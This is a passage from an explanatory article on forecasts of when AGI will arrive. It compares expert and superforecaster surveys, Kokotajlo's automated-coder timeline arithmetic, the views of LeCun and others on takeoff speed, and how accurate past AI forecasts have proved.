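| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, if it does so this century | Experts, 2026 | 2050 |
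| The same | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 |
| AGI by the forecasting site Metaculus's criteria | Site users, early 2026 | About 2033 |

In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. They warn that the forecast uses a lower standard for AGI than many definitions do. A forecasting site needs questions that someone can eventually settle, so it has to replace "AGI" with specific tests, which are usually easier to pass.

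Sarma and colleagues also mention a suspicion, based on limited data, that forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The recent surveys seem to fit this pattern, since 2047 was 24 years away in 2023 and 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. But the researchers' date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so the wait they predict has been getting shorter.

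### Clues about suddenness in the dates

The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects the experts' uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not how long they think its arrival will take. Someone who was certain AGI would appear overnight but had no idea which year would give a range just as wide.

In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups expected AGI roughly twenty years after that. This gap suggests they think many obstacles will remain after AI can reliably do a programmer's day of work.

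Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a much shorter gap. He is the lead author of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. The title gives the year its writers thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates were somewhat later because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a little before it.

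Kokotajlo's forecasts now start from an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's dates became slightly earlier again that summer. (The 2034 in the title of Voss's article goes back to January, before either revision.)

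In the summer update, the AI Futures Project explains a simple version of his reasoning. He estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, so the gain over working without it is 1. The gain doubles every five months, and an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The time needed is

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 something like a lower bound for the present speed-up. Starting from there, the wait would be about 44 months, until early 2030. The result depends more on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling at the same rate, and one of his colleagues thinks it might slow down if AI's judgement or trustworthiness becomes the limit.

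Even these forecasts account for obstacles. The group's model now includes the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, also allows for unknown steps that researchers can't skip. In a quarter of his simulations, he assumes that takeoff, from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, lasts at least six months. All the forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology permits, so regulation or a voluntary pause would make the dates later.

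### What divides the named experts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long warned of a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI crossing thresholds rather than on a date, so years of steady growth would not reassure him much.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Researchers at Google DeepMind still think AGI needs continual learning and a longer working memory. A person can hold both views by accepting premise 1, that AGI needs parts that are still missing, and rejecting premise 2, that finding them will take a long time.

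Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI will develop gradually enough for people to manage the danger. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning he gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any company to keep a decisive lead. He also expects defences to improve alongside attacks, with people's own AI assistants filtering out attempts to manipulate them, much as spam filters block junk email.

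This is mainly an argument against one actor gaining control. It depends on ideas spreading faster than the leader can exploit them, but a developer that uses unreleased models to speed up its own research might keep its lead for longer. Even if ideas spread quickly, a discontinuity would still be possible, but it would soon reach everyone.

According to Voss, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, claimed in 2024 that the industry's overemphasis on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Language models have since reached nearly perfect scores on a newer version of his benchmark, which makes the claim harder to defend, although nobody can know what other research would have achieved with the same money. Marcus, who has long wanted systems to build explicit symbolic models, has a similar complaint.

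The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Sarma and colleagues cite them on electricity in American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Even a sudden invention could therefore have gradual effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads much faster than electric motors, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that capable AI might help with its own adoption. But factories had to reorganise their work to benefit from electricity, and companies may have to do the same to benefit from AI, even though a user can open a chatbot in seconds.

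Some of these people could therefore be right at the same time. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 may not disagree with an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

Other disagreements are real. Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about whether AI threatens human survival and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superhuman AI, agree about the present state of the technology and regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but the evidence about recovery might come too late to act on.

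### How past forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, although he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued proved too cautious.

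Forecasters made the same error in the Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI had achieved this by the time the institute reported the forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

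Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a year after Murphy and colleagues published the forecast. This early success does not make the forecast wrong, but a 60 percent chance by 2040 implies only about a 6 percent chance in the first year, if the chance is the same every year. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81 percent or more and another quarter giving 30 percent or less.

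These failures involve mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, so they are weaker evidence about teaching or management. Experts have also expected progress too soon. Grace and colleagues compared their recent surveys with one from 2016 and found that researchers had moved their predictions later for 15 of the 18 tasks included in every survey. A forecaster who assumed in 2016 that experts are always too cautious would have done badly on many of those tasks.

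Company leaders' forecasts have been more useful than their reputation suggests. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. If the same error applied to their 2025 prediction of AGI within five years, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But eighteen months of forecasts about products and test scores may not show how accurate these leaders are about AGI, which could depend on a discovery nobody has made.

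*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, calculated that measured progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 75 percent, two years of progress in the scenario would take two years and eight months. They were grading their own predictions, but these were unusually specific, and outsiders can check them too.

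Widespread underestimation makes it more likely that AGI will surprise the public, but it is not evidence of a discontinuity.

### Interests, selection and expertise

Leaders of AI companies have an obvious reason to predict AGI soon, since investors pay for their chips. Sceptics can have interests too. In its article with Rossi's views, IBM also promotes its own work on structured reasoning, and academics who can't afford the largest training runs may prefer to believe that progress needs new ideas. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies could also distort forecasting markets by moving prices on questions where few others are betting.

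The choice of respondents also affects the results. People who think AI has a great future are more likely to become AI researchers. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check can't correct for who enters the field. In all their surveys, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. Both groups know the technology, so knowledge of AI alone can't explain the difference.

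Expertise in AI is most useful for judging premise 1. A researcher who has tried to make a network learn continually knows why the obvious methods fail. Judging when someone will succeed also requires guesses about investment, chip supplies, regulation and how much AI will help with the research. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. People inside the leading companies also see unreleased models, which may be one reason their short-term forecasts have been better.

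Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting in general but know less about AI than the experts do, and so far their skill has not made up for this. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so there is no direct way to tell whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible dates, as defence planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely.
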